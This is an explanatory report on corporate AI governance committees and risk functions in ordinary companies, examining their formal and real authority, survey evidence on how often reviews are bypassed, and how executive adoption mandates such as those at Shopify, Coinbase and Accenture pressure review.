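# Internal AI risk functions in ordinary companies and how adoption pressure affects their authority

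## What are internal AI risk functions, and what does authority mean for them?

An internal AI risk function is a body or team inside a company that judges whether an AI system is safe, lawful and sound enough to use. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have such teams. So do many ordinary companies, meaning those that use AI but do not mainly develop frontier models, such as banks, retailers, insurers and phone operators. Reviewers in ordinary companies deal mostly with familiar harms, such as a lending model that misjudges borrowers or a chatbot that promises refunds the company does not give. They raise these problems with colleagues whose bosses often want more AI in use, and sooner, so it matters whether a reviewer's objection can stop a system from being used.

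### Who does the reviewing

The newest of these bodies is the AI governance committee, a cross-department group that sets a company's AI policy and reviews proposed uses. Its members usually come from legal, risk, security, IT and the business units. The IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in spring 2024 for its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). Of these, 39% said their organisation had such a committee, counting those that discuss AI among other topics. Among organisations not using AI, the share was 9%. The survey probably reached companies that already take AI governance seriously, so the 39% figure may overstate how common these committees were at the time. Advice on membership tends to favour senior executives. A commentary in Fortune (2026) recommends including the chief officers for AI, information security, compliance,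 privacy and audit, along with operational leaders who know what happens when AI "actually touches the business".

Banks have an older arrangement called model risk management. Their model risk teams keep an inventory of the models the bank uses, validate them (test whether each one works as its developers intended, generally before first use) and monitor them afterwards to prevent losses from model errors. US regulators issued guidance on this in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which does not cover generative AI.

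Most large companies also employed compliance, privacy, security and legal reviewers long before chatbots, each of whom looks for one kind of problem. Many companies give these reviewers the AI work too. The IAPP found that half of AI governance professionals work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, and it describes companies that add questions about AI to their existing privacy assessments. In those companies, the AI reviewer starts with whatever standing the privacy office already had.

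### The three lines model, and a retailer's chatbot

Companies commonly use the three lines model to describe how these reviewers relate to everyone else. In this model, business units own their risks, separate risk and compliance functions challenge them, and internal audit checks both. According to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a British financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already worked with "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) popularised the model in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020, reasoning that a business also has to take risks to succeed. It reissued the model in July 2026 with its core unchanged.

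Suppose a retailer's head of customer service wants a chatbot to answer questions about orders, prices and returns. She has found a vendor and would like the bot live before Christmas. She and her team are the first line, meaning they benefit from the bot and own its risks, including the risk that it gives customers wrong information, even though a vendor supplies it. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), says a business is as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another firm built the agent, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

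After she files a proposal, someone sorts it by danger, a step called risk tiering that reserves full review for the more dangerous uses. Sources disagree about which tier a customer chatbot belongs in. Carbone (2026), general counsel of the American Arbitration Association, suggests in *When Tech Leads and Legal Follows* that any system dealing directly with customers should trigger legal review automatically. Kovrr's *What an AI Risk Committee Can Do That a Manager Cannot* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI governance software, would require only registration and periodic sampling for customer-facing assistants. If the retailer has adopted the lighter rule, its AI governance committee may never discuss the bot.

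Say it has adopted the stricter one. The proposal now goes to the second line, the risk and compliance functions that challenge the business units. The privacy officer asks what personal data the vendor will receive. The lawyers compare the bot's answers on returns with consumer law and the retailer's own terms, because a company can be held responsible for its chatbot's false answers. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement refund later, and a tribunal held the airline responsible. The security team tries to make the bot misbehave. In January 2024 a customer of DPD, a British parcel firm, got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem criticising the company, and DPD switched it off. Somebody should also check that the bot reads prices from a live database. Shoppers at Woolworths, Australia's largest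 supermarket chain, found errors in the prices of basic items from its assistant, Olive, which also produced remarks about its "mother". Those remarks seem to have come from scripts that staff wrote years earlier, which a review of only the new language model could easily have missed. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, recounts all three cases in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026).

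The findings go to the committee, the head of customer service replies to them, and the company decides whether to launch. The three lines model does not settle who makes that decision when there is disagreement. The IIA's text says that people in second-line roles provide "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", and does not include a veto. They are part of management and "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to, and the business unit remains responsible for managing the risk. Some practitioners approve of this arrangement. Norman Marks, a writer on governance and risk, argues in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* that a risk function exists to help managers make better decisions, and he prefers the new wording to earlier versions in which the second line oversaw the first. On his view, reviewers have no reason to complain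 if they cannot block the chatbot. A company that wants its reviewers to be able to block a launch has to write that power into their charter.

Internal audit, the third line, comes in later. Its staff would not normally retest the bot. They would check whether the privacy, legal and security reviews took place and were done well, and report their findings to the board as well as to management. Schuett, in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), describes them as people who "supervise the supervisors". That role is hard to reconcile with the advice to put the chief audit executive on the AI governance committee. The IIA protects auditors' independence by keeping them out of management's decisions, and an auditor who has voted to approve the chatbot would find it hard to judge that approval independently.

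### What reviewers may be allowed to do

Charters differ a great deal in the powers they grant. From weakest to strongest, these run roughly as follows.

- Advise. The committee warns the head of customer service that the bot got return deadlines wrong in testing. She may launch it anyway. Some large companies describe their senior bodies in these terms: in the IAPP's case studies, Mastercard's AI and Data Council "advises" departments on how to reduce risks, and the Responsible AI Council at Boston Consulting Group provides "review and guidance" on high-risk uses.
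- Attach conditions. The bot may go live if it passes every refund request to a human, or if it handles order tracking and nothing else. Someone then has to check in February that the conditions still hold.
- Approve. The launch needs the committee's signature. If the committee refuses, the proposal goes up to an executive, who can sign a risk acceptance, a recorded decision to go ahead despite a risk the reviewers have identified. The committee can therefore cause delay, and it can make somebody put a name to the decision, but it cannot keep the bot off the website.
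- Block. No executive can sign over the committee's refusal. The bot stays off until the reviewers change their minds or someone at the top changes the rules. TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, comes close to this in practice, since it holds AI tools back from staff and customers until testing has shown them to be safe, although the IAPP does not identify who there could overrule a bad test result.
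- Suspend after launch, or stop authority. In mid-December the bot starts quoting November's prices, and the committee can have it switched off that afternoon. This takes more nerve than blocking a proposal. By then customers are using the bot, and the call centre may have let its temporary staff go.
- Escalate to the board. The reviewers take their objection past the executives to the directors. Escalation stops nothing by itself, and a committee could have this right without any right to block. It belongs at the strong end because the board can overrule the chief executive. The IIA notes that regulators may require chief risk and compliance officers to have a direct line to the board, mostly in financial institutions. A retailer would usually have to choose to provide one.

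A company can easily put the stronger powers on paper. The *Artificial Intelligence Governance Charter* (2023) is a template with blanks for the company's name, logo and line of business, and it sets out the committee's "decision-making authority" along with its composition and duties. Kovrr finds that the widely available templates mostly give the committee final approval over high-risk systems, a veto over models already running, and rights of inspection. The Mastercard and Boston Consulting Group accounts use much more modest verbs, but a filled-in template doesn't show that a company has the stronger committee.

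### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but if he knows far more about it and wants roughly what she wants, she risks choosing something worse. So an uninformed boss approves what he proposes, which gives him real authority without any formal authority. He gains more of it when she has too many decisions to make or too little time for each.

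A review committee is not the boss of the team whose proposal it judges, so the fit is loose, but it too can have formal authority without real authority. Suppose the retailer's committee has the right to block systems but reviews twelve in a ninety-minute meeting (Kovrr's example), relying on summaries that others prepared. The customer service team writes the chatbot's summary, and nobody on the committee has tried the bot. If the committee approves it, the customer service team has in effect made the decision. Conversely, a security engineer who can only advise has real authority without formal authority if her record of being right leads product teams to change their plans whenever she objects.

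Counting refusals is therefore a poor way to measure real authority. A committee that has never turned anything down may be a rubber stamp, or it may be so well informed and respected that teams fix or drop their proposals before the meeting.

Bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical review by independent experts who have enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. The Federal Reserve treats expertise, independence and standing as separate requirements, and a committee could easily be expert and independent but lack standing.

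### Overruled, never asked, or not there

Suppose the chatbot goes wrong in January and the press reports that the retailer launched it without proper oversight. Gal similarly concludes that Air Canada and DPD launched customer-facing AI "without adequate oversight". An outsider could use that phrase for at least three quite different histories.

The reviewers may have tested the bot, found that it misstated the returns policy and objected, only for an executive who knew of the objection to launch it anyway. This is a loss of authority, and the charter determines which kind. If the committee had only the right to advise, the executive broke no rule, but the reviewers lost the real authority they might have hoped for. If it had the right to block, the executive overrode its formal authority too. The executive may still have been right in either case, because reviewers sometimes object to good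 systems and a signed risk acceptance can be sound judgement.

Sometimes nobody asks the committee about a launch, and whether it has lost authority depends on why. Suppose a customer service team launches a chatbot without the committee's review. If the team skipped a required review, or described the bot as a small upgrade to the help page so that it would land in a lower tier, the committee has lost authority just as it would if an executive had overruled it, but there is no objection on file to show this. If the committee had itself decided that assistants of this type need only registration, it has lost no authority, because it chose to delegate the decision, as a body with too much to review has to. The hardest case to classify is the one in which executives raise the threshold for review, or move the final sign-off to the technology chief, so that fewer proposals reach the committee.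 Every later launch follows the rules, but the committee lost authority when the rules changed.

Survey figures on consultation usually cannot separate these cases. In preliminary results that Carbone reports, from 262 senior leaders in the United States and Canada, 57% said the chief technology or information officer has the final say over new AI systems and 5% said the chief legal officer does. Legal or compliance teams contributed to governance decisions in 29% of organisations, against 91% for IT. The figures do not show whether the teams that did not contribute had a right to be consulted, or had been consulted in the past. Late consultation is an intermediate case. The consultancy Bain describes executives who typically bring in risk and control leaders too late to influence a project, when they can only approve or reject it. If the retailer's lawyers first hear of the chatbot in the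 week before launch, they have been consulted only in a limited sense.

Finally, the retailer may have had no AI committee and nobody in legal or security assigned to look at AI. Customers may suffer just as much, but nobody lost authority because nobody had any. The IAPP points out that a committee might be irrelevant for a smaller company, so not having one isn't always a fault. If a company had a committee and dissolved it, the committee lost all its authority at that point, not when the chatbot launched.

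Measuring a committee's authority therefore takes more than one number. Kovrr suggests that committees track both their override rate, which is how often a deployment went ahead despite an objection, and the share of the company's AI systems that went into use without passing any checkpoint. The override rate alone is easy to misread because it falls both when teams start to heed objections and when they stop bringing proposals to the people who might object.

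## Can these functions say no, and how often are they bypassed?

Companies rarely publish how often they launch AI systems without review or over a reviewer's objection, so outsiders depend on surveys in which managers describe their own organisations. According to these surveys, most reviewers can advise but not veto, and about half of managers at large US companies know of at least one occasion when their company bypassed its review process. How often this happens is much less clear, and none of the organisations behind these surveys reports how many systems reviewers have stopped.

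### Powers on paper

*Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (Frimpong and Botchey, 2026) asked about formal authority most directly. It surveyed senior managers at 351 organisations in six world regions, about a fifth of them in banking, finance or insurance. It asked whether each organisation had any of six kinds of AI governance role, such as a chief AI officer, a responsible AI lead or an AI governance committee, and how much authority the most senior one had. Of the 285 managers who answered the question on authority, 58 said the role could veto or approve AI systems, 113 called it advisory but influential, 56 said it was limited to documentation and compliance, 39 called it symbolic, and 19 were not sure.

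That is about one in five with a veto, but the denominator is unreliable. Frimpong and Botchey present these answers as coming from organisations with at least one governance role, but their breakdown of the sample implies that only about 214 organisations had one. At least 71 people must therefore have rated the authority of a role their organisation did not have. If all 58 reported vetoes came from those 214 organisations, the share rises to 27%.

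Two other features of the survey probably push the figure up. The "veto or approve" category combines the power to block with the weaker right to approve, which an executive can override with a risk acceptance. The researchers also built their list of organisations partly by searching websites and job advertisements for phrases such as "AI governance committee", which would tend to find companies that had one.

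Most people in these roles are not very senior. Of 284 respondents, 22 placed the highest such role among the company's top executives, 95 at vice-president or director level and 106 among managers or senior managers. In 43 organisations it was a committee without a formal leader. When asked whom the role reported to, 79 respondents did not know, which was the most common answer. The chief risk officer was next with 48, and the chief executive and the board had 56 between them. Frimpong and Botchey had specified that respondents should know their organisation's governance structures and reporting systems well, so this uncertainty suggests that some of these roles have little presence inside the company. Sixty-five organisations had a dedicated team of five or more, 69 had two to four people, and 24 had no dedicated resources.

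Governance staff describe similar problems. In the IAPP's 2024 survey, 44% named the lack of a clear mandate as an obstacle to reporting on AI governance, and 35% said their function lacked representation at senior levels. Only 10% cited a lack of board support. A board can support AI governance in general and still leave governance staff out of the meetings where executives decide on launches. The IAPP produced its report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, but software would not provide a clear mandate or senior representation.

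*About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey of 514 chief information security officers by IANS, a security research firm, and Artico Search, a recruiter. Between 15% and 19% of them, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. Some of their companies may have given the job to a committee instead.

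When one executive owns AI governance, which executive it is depends on the company's size. At companies with revenue under $1 billion, it is most often the security chief (26%). Between $1 billion and $10 billion, it is the chief information officer (38%). Above $10 billion, it is a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%), just ahead of the chief information officer (18%), though only 73 respondents worked at companies that large and the lead amounts to about three people. So above $1 billion in revenue, governance tends to belong to an executive who is also responsible for getting AI into use. Under the three lines model, that comes close to having the first line review itself. Board committees rarely make up for this, since only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the others had a fully working one on AI ethics or responsible AI.

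Large technology companies report much stronger powers. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a poll of 500 US business leaders at technology firms with at least 5,000 employees. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders could, on their own authority, halt a high-priority or revenue-generating project that failed the company's safety and ethical guardrails. Another 42% said the board or chief executive would have to step in, so reviewers there can only escalate.

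Company size probably explains part of the gap between EY's 50% and Frimpong and Botchey's one in five, since 45% of the organisations in the latter survey had fewer than 250 employees. Some of EY's technology firms may also develop frontier models, which would mean they are not ordinary companies. EY also asked a narrower question, about projects that had already failed an established guardrail, where the reviewer is applying a rule that management has accepted. A reviewer who only suspects that customers will misread the retailer's chatbot may not have the power to stop it. EY does not report how many of these leaders had ever halted a project.

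Weaker evidence points the other way. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, cite a survey by the audit firm Schellman in which 42% of organisations gave authority over AI governance to a single role, typically the chief information officer. They add that this person "often lacks authority to halt a deployment", but give no figure.

### Switching off a system that is already running

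The right to stop an AI system is of little use if nobody knows how to do it. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 people in audit, governance, security, privacy and emerging technology how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident. In the poll, 56% did not know, 32% thought it would take an hour or less, and 7% said longer.

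A privacy officer may not know how long a shutdown takes even when the engineer who runs the system does, so this ignorance doesn't show that a company can't shut its system down. But these are the people who would raise the alarm, and most of them could not tell an executive how long the system would keep running. Shutdown is probably easier in a security incident, since security teams commonly have emergency powers to take systems offline. It is less obvious who has emergency powers over a chatbot that quotes last month's prices. ISACA also found that 20% did not know who would be ultimately responsible for AI. Most of the others named the board or executives (28%), the chief information or technology officer (18%) or the security chief (13%).

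The timing of human review matters more with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, because an agent may have acted before anyone looks. In ISACA's poll, 36% said humans approve most AI-generated actions beforehand, 26% said people review selected decisions afterwards, 11% said people step in only when alerted, and 20% did not know. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) covers a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics, a research firm. Of these leaders, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, while 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities across most or all of their agents. An organisation that monitors every agent but cannot reverse what they do would not count towards the 6%.

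Nearly half of organisations are unsure whether they support "kill switch" mechanisms for AI, and around 40% support them, according to *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), a release from the security company Trend Micro on a survey of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers. The release does not give the number of organisations that already have a kill switch.

### Going around the reviewers

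The most direct evidence of bypassing comes from a survey that EY (2026) released in September. EY questioned 202 senior decision-makers, whom it called senior AI executives, at US public companies valued above a billion dollars. According to Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, yet 47% acknowledged that their company had bypassed governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports the 47% as the share of AI decision-makers who know of such a bypass. Neely's wording leaves unclear whether the 47% is of all 202 respondents or only of the 91% whose companies were piloting or deploying agents, but the difference is small, about 95 people versus 86.

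The 47% includes any company where this happened "at some point", so a company that skipped one review in three years counts the same as one that skips a review every week. "Bypassed" could also mean that a team never told the committee about its project, an executive launched over an objection, or a manager cut a two-week review to two days. The figure therefore doesn't distinguish between functions that were overruled and those that nobody consulted. The true share of companies may well be higher, because respondents could report only the bypasses they knew about, and 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.

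Neely also reports that 92% of organisations that put deployments through formal assurance review found problems. This is a share of organisations, not of reviews, so an organisation that ran fifty reviews and found a problem in only one would count. Neely says the reviews went on to change deployment decisions, which is the closest this evidence comes to showing reviewers stopping something. He doesn't say how many decisions changed, though, and a change could mean a delay, an extra condition or a cancelled launch. EY also sells assurance, so the finding that assurance reviews are useful needs support from a source that doesn't sell it.

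In EY's March poll of technology companies, executives said that 52% of department-level AI initiatives were operating without formal approval or oversight. The figure is presumably rough, since respondents were estimating how many projects their company's approval process had missed. In the same poll, 70% said their company managed AI approvals and guardrails centrally. Departments may be ignoring the central process, or the process may exempt small projects. For example, if the committee at the retailer described earlier chose not to review the marketing team's tool for drafting product descriptions, the tool would count as operating without formal approval, even though the committee had lost no authority.

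In a Trend Micro survey of 3,700 respondents, 67% said they had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven described those concerns as "extreme" but overridden to keep pace with competitors and internal demand. It is unclear from the release whether that means one in seven of all respondents (about 530 people, or 14%) or of those who felt pressured (about 350 people, or just under 10% of all respondents).

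Only the smaller group, the one in seven, describes an outcome, so it is the group that matters for authority. A manager who feels pressured may refuse anyway, or may look again and decide that the concern was minor. Even in the smaller group, it is unclear who did the overriding. Trend Micro surveyed business as well as IT decision-makers, so some respondents may have set aside their own concerns or those of a security colleague. The survey therefore supports the claim that roughly one decision-maker in ten has seen a serious security objection overruled, but not that two-thirds of reviewers have been overruled.

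Reviewers sound less confident than EY's executives. Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026), produced with the software vendor konaAI, covers 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders. Of these, 25.5% said their organisation used AI with strong governance in place, 33% called the governance moderate and 24.5% called it limited. Asked about problems with AI tools in compliance work, 42% mentioned unknown or unmanaged use by employees. More than half of the respondents worked at companies with fewer than 5,000 employees, while EY surveyed billion-dollar companies, so the difference in confidence may reflect company size as much as the respondents' jobs.

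The surveys' figures for written policies also need caution. EY found written policies at 98% of large US public companies, Trend Micro found "comprehensive" AI policies at 38% of organisations, and IBM found finished governance policies at 32% of organisations that had suffered a data breach. These results are compatible because the surveys covered different companies and used different definitions of "policy", which is a reason to distrust any single figure for how many companies govern their AI.

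### Did controls weaken between 2025 and 2026?

Most of these surveys record a single moment, but IBM's annual study of data breaches has figures for the same six AI governance controls in two successive years. IBM's press release *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) describes the latest round, in which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The press release leaves out the controls, but ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) lists them.

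| Control | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval process for AI deployments | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| AI governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Employee training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unsanctioned AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) | 22% | 25% |

The widely repeated statement that five of six controls declined matches IBM's numbers. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) also reports that approval before deployment, the control closest to a power to block, fell from 45% to 38%. These declines would be rare evidence of review weakening over time, but they do not show that companies dropped the controls.

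There is good reason to doubt that companies gave up their approval processes. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) explains that each year's study recruits a different set of organisations, which the researchers match on characteristics such as industry, headcount, location and size of breach. Nobody therefore observed a company giving up its process, and the 2026 group may simply contain more companies that never had one.

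A more serious doubt is which organisations the percentages cover. Help Net Security's *Average global data breach cost now $4.44 million* gives the 2025 study's 34% for audits as a share of organisations that already had AI governance policies. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* similarly treats the approval figure as a share of firms with governance controls. Only 37% of the 2025 sample had finished policies. ComplexDiscovery and Security Management mention no such restriction for 2026.

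Whether strict approval became more or less common depends on whether the restriction applied in both years. If it did, the share of all breached organisations with strict approval fell steeply, from about 17% in 2025 (45% of 37%) to about 12% in 2026 (38% of 32%). But the 45% and 38% would then come from only about 220 and 190 organisations, and a seven-point gap between groups that small could easily arise by chance even in random samples. If the restriction applied only in 2025, the share more than doubled, from about 17% to 38%. The claim of a decline is safe only if IBM used the same base in both years and the two samples were alike.

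Five quite different controls also dropped by similar amounts, between five and seven points each, which looks more like the result of a change in who answered, or in the question, than of five separate decisions by management. The 2026 version of the question added three response options, including one for coordination between governance and security teams, which only 19% selected.

The share of breached organisations without a finished AI governance policy rose from 63% to 68%, but ComplexDiscovery's breakdown shows that the share with no policy at all fell. Of all breached organisations in the sample, those with no policy fell from 41% to 35%, while those still drafting one rose from 22% to 33%. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi report the 68% as the share with no policy "at all", which is nearly twice the true figure. Such errors are common enough in writing on AI governance that it is worth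 checking exactly what a statistic from these surveys measures before relying on it.

IBM's figures for shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without the company's approval or knowledge, changed much more. ComplexDiscovery reports that 43% of the 2026 sample had security incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20%. Part of the rise may come from wording, because Help Net Security described the 2025 figure as breaches "due to" shadow AI, a stricter test than incidents "involving" it. But wording alone probably doesn't explain a doubling. Since reviewers cannot object to a tool they don't know about, this is probably the best evidence in any of these surveys that staff are bypassing reviewers more often, at least in organisations that have had a breach.

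The sample limits how widely that finding applies. Ponemon chose organisations by judgement instead of at random and considers the sample biased toward companies with mature privacy and security programmes. The study also covered only companies that had suffered a breach, so it left out any that avoided one because of their reviewers.

### Who pays for the surveys, and who answers them

Nearly every sponsor can gain business when readers worry about weak controls. EY offers assurance and consulting, Trend Micro sells AI security, IBM sells identity and security products, konaAI sells compliance software, and Artico recruits the kind of security executives whose new job titles its survey describes. Not every result fits this motive, though. EY's finding that half of large technology companies let governance leaders halt projects on their own is reassuring, and IBM left the decline in controls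 out of its press release, although publicizing it could have helped sell its products.

The motive probably affects the questions more than the arithmetic. In EY's March poll, 85% of technology executives prioritised speed to market, managing risks as the technology evolves, while 15% prioritised "exhaustive" vetting before launch and "total" regulatory alignment. Few managers would say they want exhaustive vetting, and a company with a demanding but finite review would have to join the 85%. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a survey of 3,600 decision-makers in which 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control. Almost any conscientious manager could agree with that, even one whose reviewers block bad systems every month.

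Headlines can make survey answers sound even more definite. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports that nearly eight in ten executives say their company could not pass an AI governance audit, based on a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton. In the detailed figures, 7% of executives at organisations still piloting AI were "very confident" of passing an independent audit within 90 days, compared with 74% where AI was fully integrated. If the headline figure counts everyone who was less than very confident, it includes executives who expected to pass.

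Frimpong and Botchey asked respondents to rate the maturity of their own organisation's AI governance from 1 to 5. The average was 2.94 in a group of 72 organisations with no formal AI governance roles, and 2.57 in a group of 113, nearly all of which had such roles. The researchers used the rating itself when sorting organisations into groups, which exaggerates the contrast, but the group without formal roles still rated itself near the middle of the scale. The lower ratings in the other group may reflect that people who have built a review process know more about what is wrong with it.

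Self-reporting distorts figures on bypassing, and it is hard to tell whether it makes them too high or too low. An executive who approved a shortcut has reason to keep quiet about it, and one who never heard of the shortcut cannot report it. A security chief who wants a bigger budget has reason to remember every case. Anonymity makes it less embarrassing to admit a shortcut, but it doesn't uncover shortcuts that respondents don't know about.

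A count of blocked deployments would avoid much of this, because companies could check their records of refusals, but none of these surveys includes one. EY reports the share of organisations whose reviews found problems, and Trend Micro reports the share of managers who saw extreme concerns overridden. OneTrust, a governance software vendor, found that 96% of respondents had seen governance requirements slow or complicate at least one initiative, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026). That suggests reviewers can at least delay projects. But a respondent would count toward the 96% whether reviewers stopped a project or it launched unchanged after a six-week wait.

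## How do adoption mandates and executive incentives weaken review?

Nearly half of the executives in EY's September survey said their company had bypassed AI governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline. Some of the pressure behind such deadlines comes from company leaders. Since 2025, chief executives have told staff to use AI, tracked how often they do, and in some companies made it a condition of promotion or of keeping a job. These adoption mandates are instructions, targets or rewards from leadership that require staff or units to use or deploy AI.

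An adoption mandate can weaken review even if no one intends it to, because it raises the consequences of delay for the person who wants to launch without raising the consequences of failure. Surveys document the pressure well, but researchers do not seem to have measured whether it leads reviewers to stop fewer systems, so that claim rests on reasoning about incentives.

### What the mandates required

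In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce software company Shopify, posted an internal memo on X because he expected someone to leak it. He told staff that using AI well was now "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify", and that AI should dominate the prototype stage of their projects. Before a team could ask for more people, it had to show why it couldn't do the work with AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Shopify would also add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. In the long passages of the memo published in Workplace Journal's *Shopify CEO calls for reflexive AI use as "baseline expectation"* (2025), Lütke mentions only these reviews and the monthly business reviews, not legal, security or risk review.

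The omission may not mean much. Lütke listed tools that Shopify already provided, such as Copilot and Cursor, so somebody had presumably vetted them, and building a prototype is not the same as launching a product. His headcount rule could matter more to reviewers. Suppose a team wants two more people, and the privacy officer refuses to let it use the AI tool that would do their work. The team might cite her refusal to justify hiring, in which case the rule does her no harm. But if the team's manager decides that it should have found a tool she would accept, the team gets neither the tool nor the staff, and it has a grievance against her.

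*Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gave engineers until the end of the week to get set up on two AI coding assistants the company had licensed. He had heard that getting every engineer onto them could take quarters. He asked only for setup by the deadline, and told engineers that daily use could wait for training. Those who missed the deadline had to meet him on Saturday, and he fired the ones without a good reason. He also wanted AI to write half of the company's code by the end of that quarter, up from about a third.

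Armstrong said he "went rogue", but he didn't explain why colleagues had expected the rollout to take so long. It is therefore unclear whether he overruled reviewers who planned to test the assistants' security or only a schedule for training sessions.

In May 2026 Armstrong cut 14% of Coinbase's staff, citing a crypto downturn as well as AI, and limited the hierarchy to five layers below himself. "Layers slow things down and create coordination tax," he wrote (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Coinbase didn't just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI*). Each leader was to have 15 or more direct reports, and some teams might consist of one person directing AI agents that do the work of engineers, designers and product managers. Armstrong was talking about managers, not compliance or security staff, but a manager with 15 reports has less time to notice a skipped review, and a team of one has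 no colleague who might point it out.

In February 2026, the consulting firm Accenture told associate directors and senior managers in an email that they would need "regular adoption" of AI to reach leadership positions. It also began collecting some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools. The Financial Times saw the email, and its report appears in The Irish Times as *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). Two people familiar with the change described some of the tools as "broken slop generators". Counting log-ins gives managers who agree a reason to open the tools every week anyway, and little reason to report bad answers. If managers don't report problems, reviewers lose a source of warnings.

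Neither the quoted parts of the email nor Accenture's statement to the newspaper mentions review. But Accenture exempted staff in 12 European countries, its division for US federal contracts and some joint ventures. The newspaper gives no reason for the exemptions. Employment law and client contracts are plausible explanations, and if they are correct, lawyers limited the mandate before it took effect.

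The accounting firm KPMG and the doorbell maker Ring also link AI use to employees' advancement or pay, according to Fortune (2026). In a poll of 500 finance executives by the recruitment firm Selby Jennings, nearly a quarter said their firms tie raises, bonuses or promotions to AI skills (KSL, *Wall Street firms tie bonuses, promotions to AI skills, survey finds*). Another 30% said employees must disclose their AI use in performance reviews. Those disclosures might help a risk team find tools it didn't know about, but employees who want a good rating have a reason to leave out unapproved ones.

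### What a usage target did at one company

The best evidence on what a mandate does comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which studies a large medical-device company in China under the pseudonym MedTech Corp. In March 2025 the company gave its roughly 5,000 non-production employees an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required everyone to send it at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target got a formal warning the first time and a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay after that.

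The mandate got more people to use the tool. Another 31.2% first used it in April and 9.1% in May, bringing the total to about 55%. But 95% of users sent no more than 220 queries in a month, and many rushed to reach 200 as the month ended. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and classified 31% as exact repeats, personal or off-task.

Three months later, after branches complained that the target of 200 was too high, headquarters halved it. Some branches switched at once and others later or not at all, so the researchers could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales rose 7% among sales staff, the only group whose individual output the researchers could observe. The branches were not assigned at random, which leaves some doubt, but before the switch,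 sales in the branches that switched had followed the same trend as sales elsewhere.

Gong and colleagues did not study risk review, but their findings bear on it because usage figures can be used as evidence when a company debates whether to keep a tool. If MedTech's security team had asked to suspend the assistant in May 2025, an executive could have replied that staff were sending it up to 200 queries a month each. Nearly a third of those queries were worthless, but the executive probably wouldn't have known, since headquarters did not look at usage or query content even when it relaxed the target. It announced the change in a memo that some branches treated as only a guideline, and 15 branches were still enforcing the 200-query target months later, in December.

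Some employers now say that they avoid rewarding AI use for its own sake. Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, gives no credit for how much employees use AI or how much time they save, according to Stoller's *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (2026). It bases bonuses partly on company-level targets that its vice president of AI acceleration calls "almost unachievable" without reshaping the work around AI. Managers also receive regular reports on each employee's AI use, and employees who don't adopt an "AI-native mindset" gradually move towards a rating of under-delivering. This approach probably produces fewer junk queries than a usage quota, but a team that misses its targets because it waited for a security review is no better off than under a quota. A risk team might like Mimecast's rule that employees with higher AI certifications get a larger allowance of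 AI usage.

### Executives' jobs and pay

Executives who issue mandates are themselves under pressure. The software company Dataiku (2026) had the Harris Poll survey 600 chief information officers at large companies around the turn of the year. 74% said their role would be at risk if their company failed to deliver measurable business gains from AI within two years, and 71% thought their AI budget would probably be cut or frozen if they missed targets by mid-2026. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reports a later poll of 900 chief executives, in which 80% said their own job would be at risk by the end of 2026 if AI failed to deliver, and 62% said their board was pressing for measurable results.

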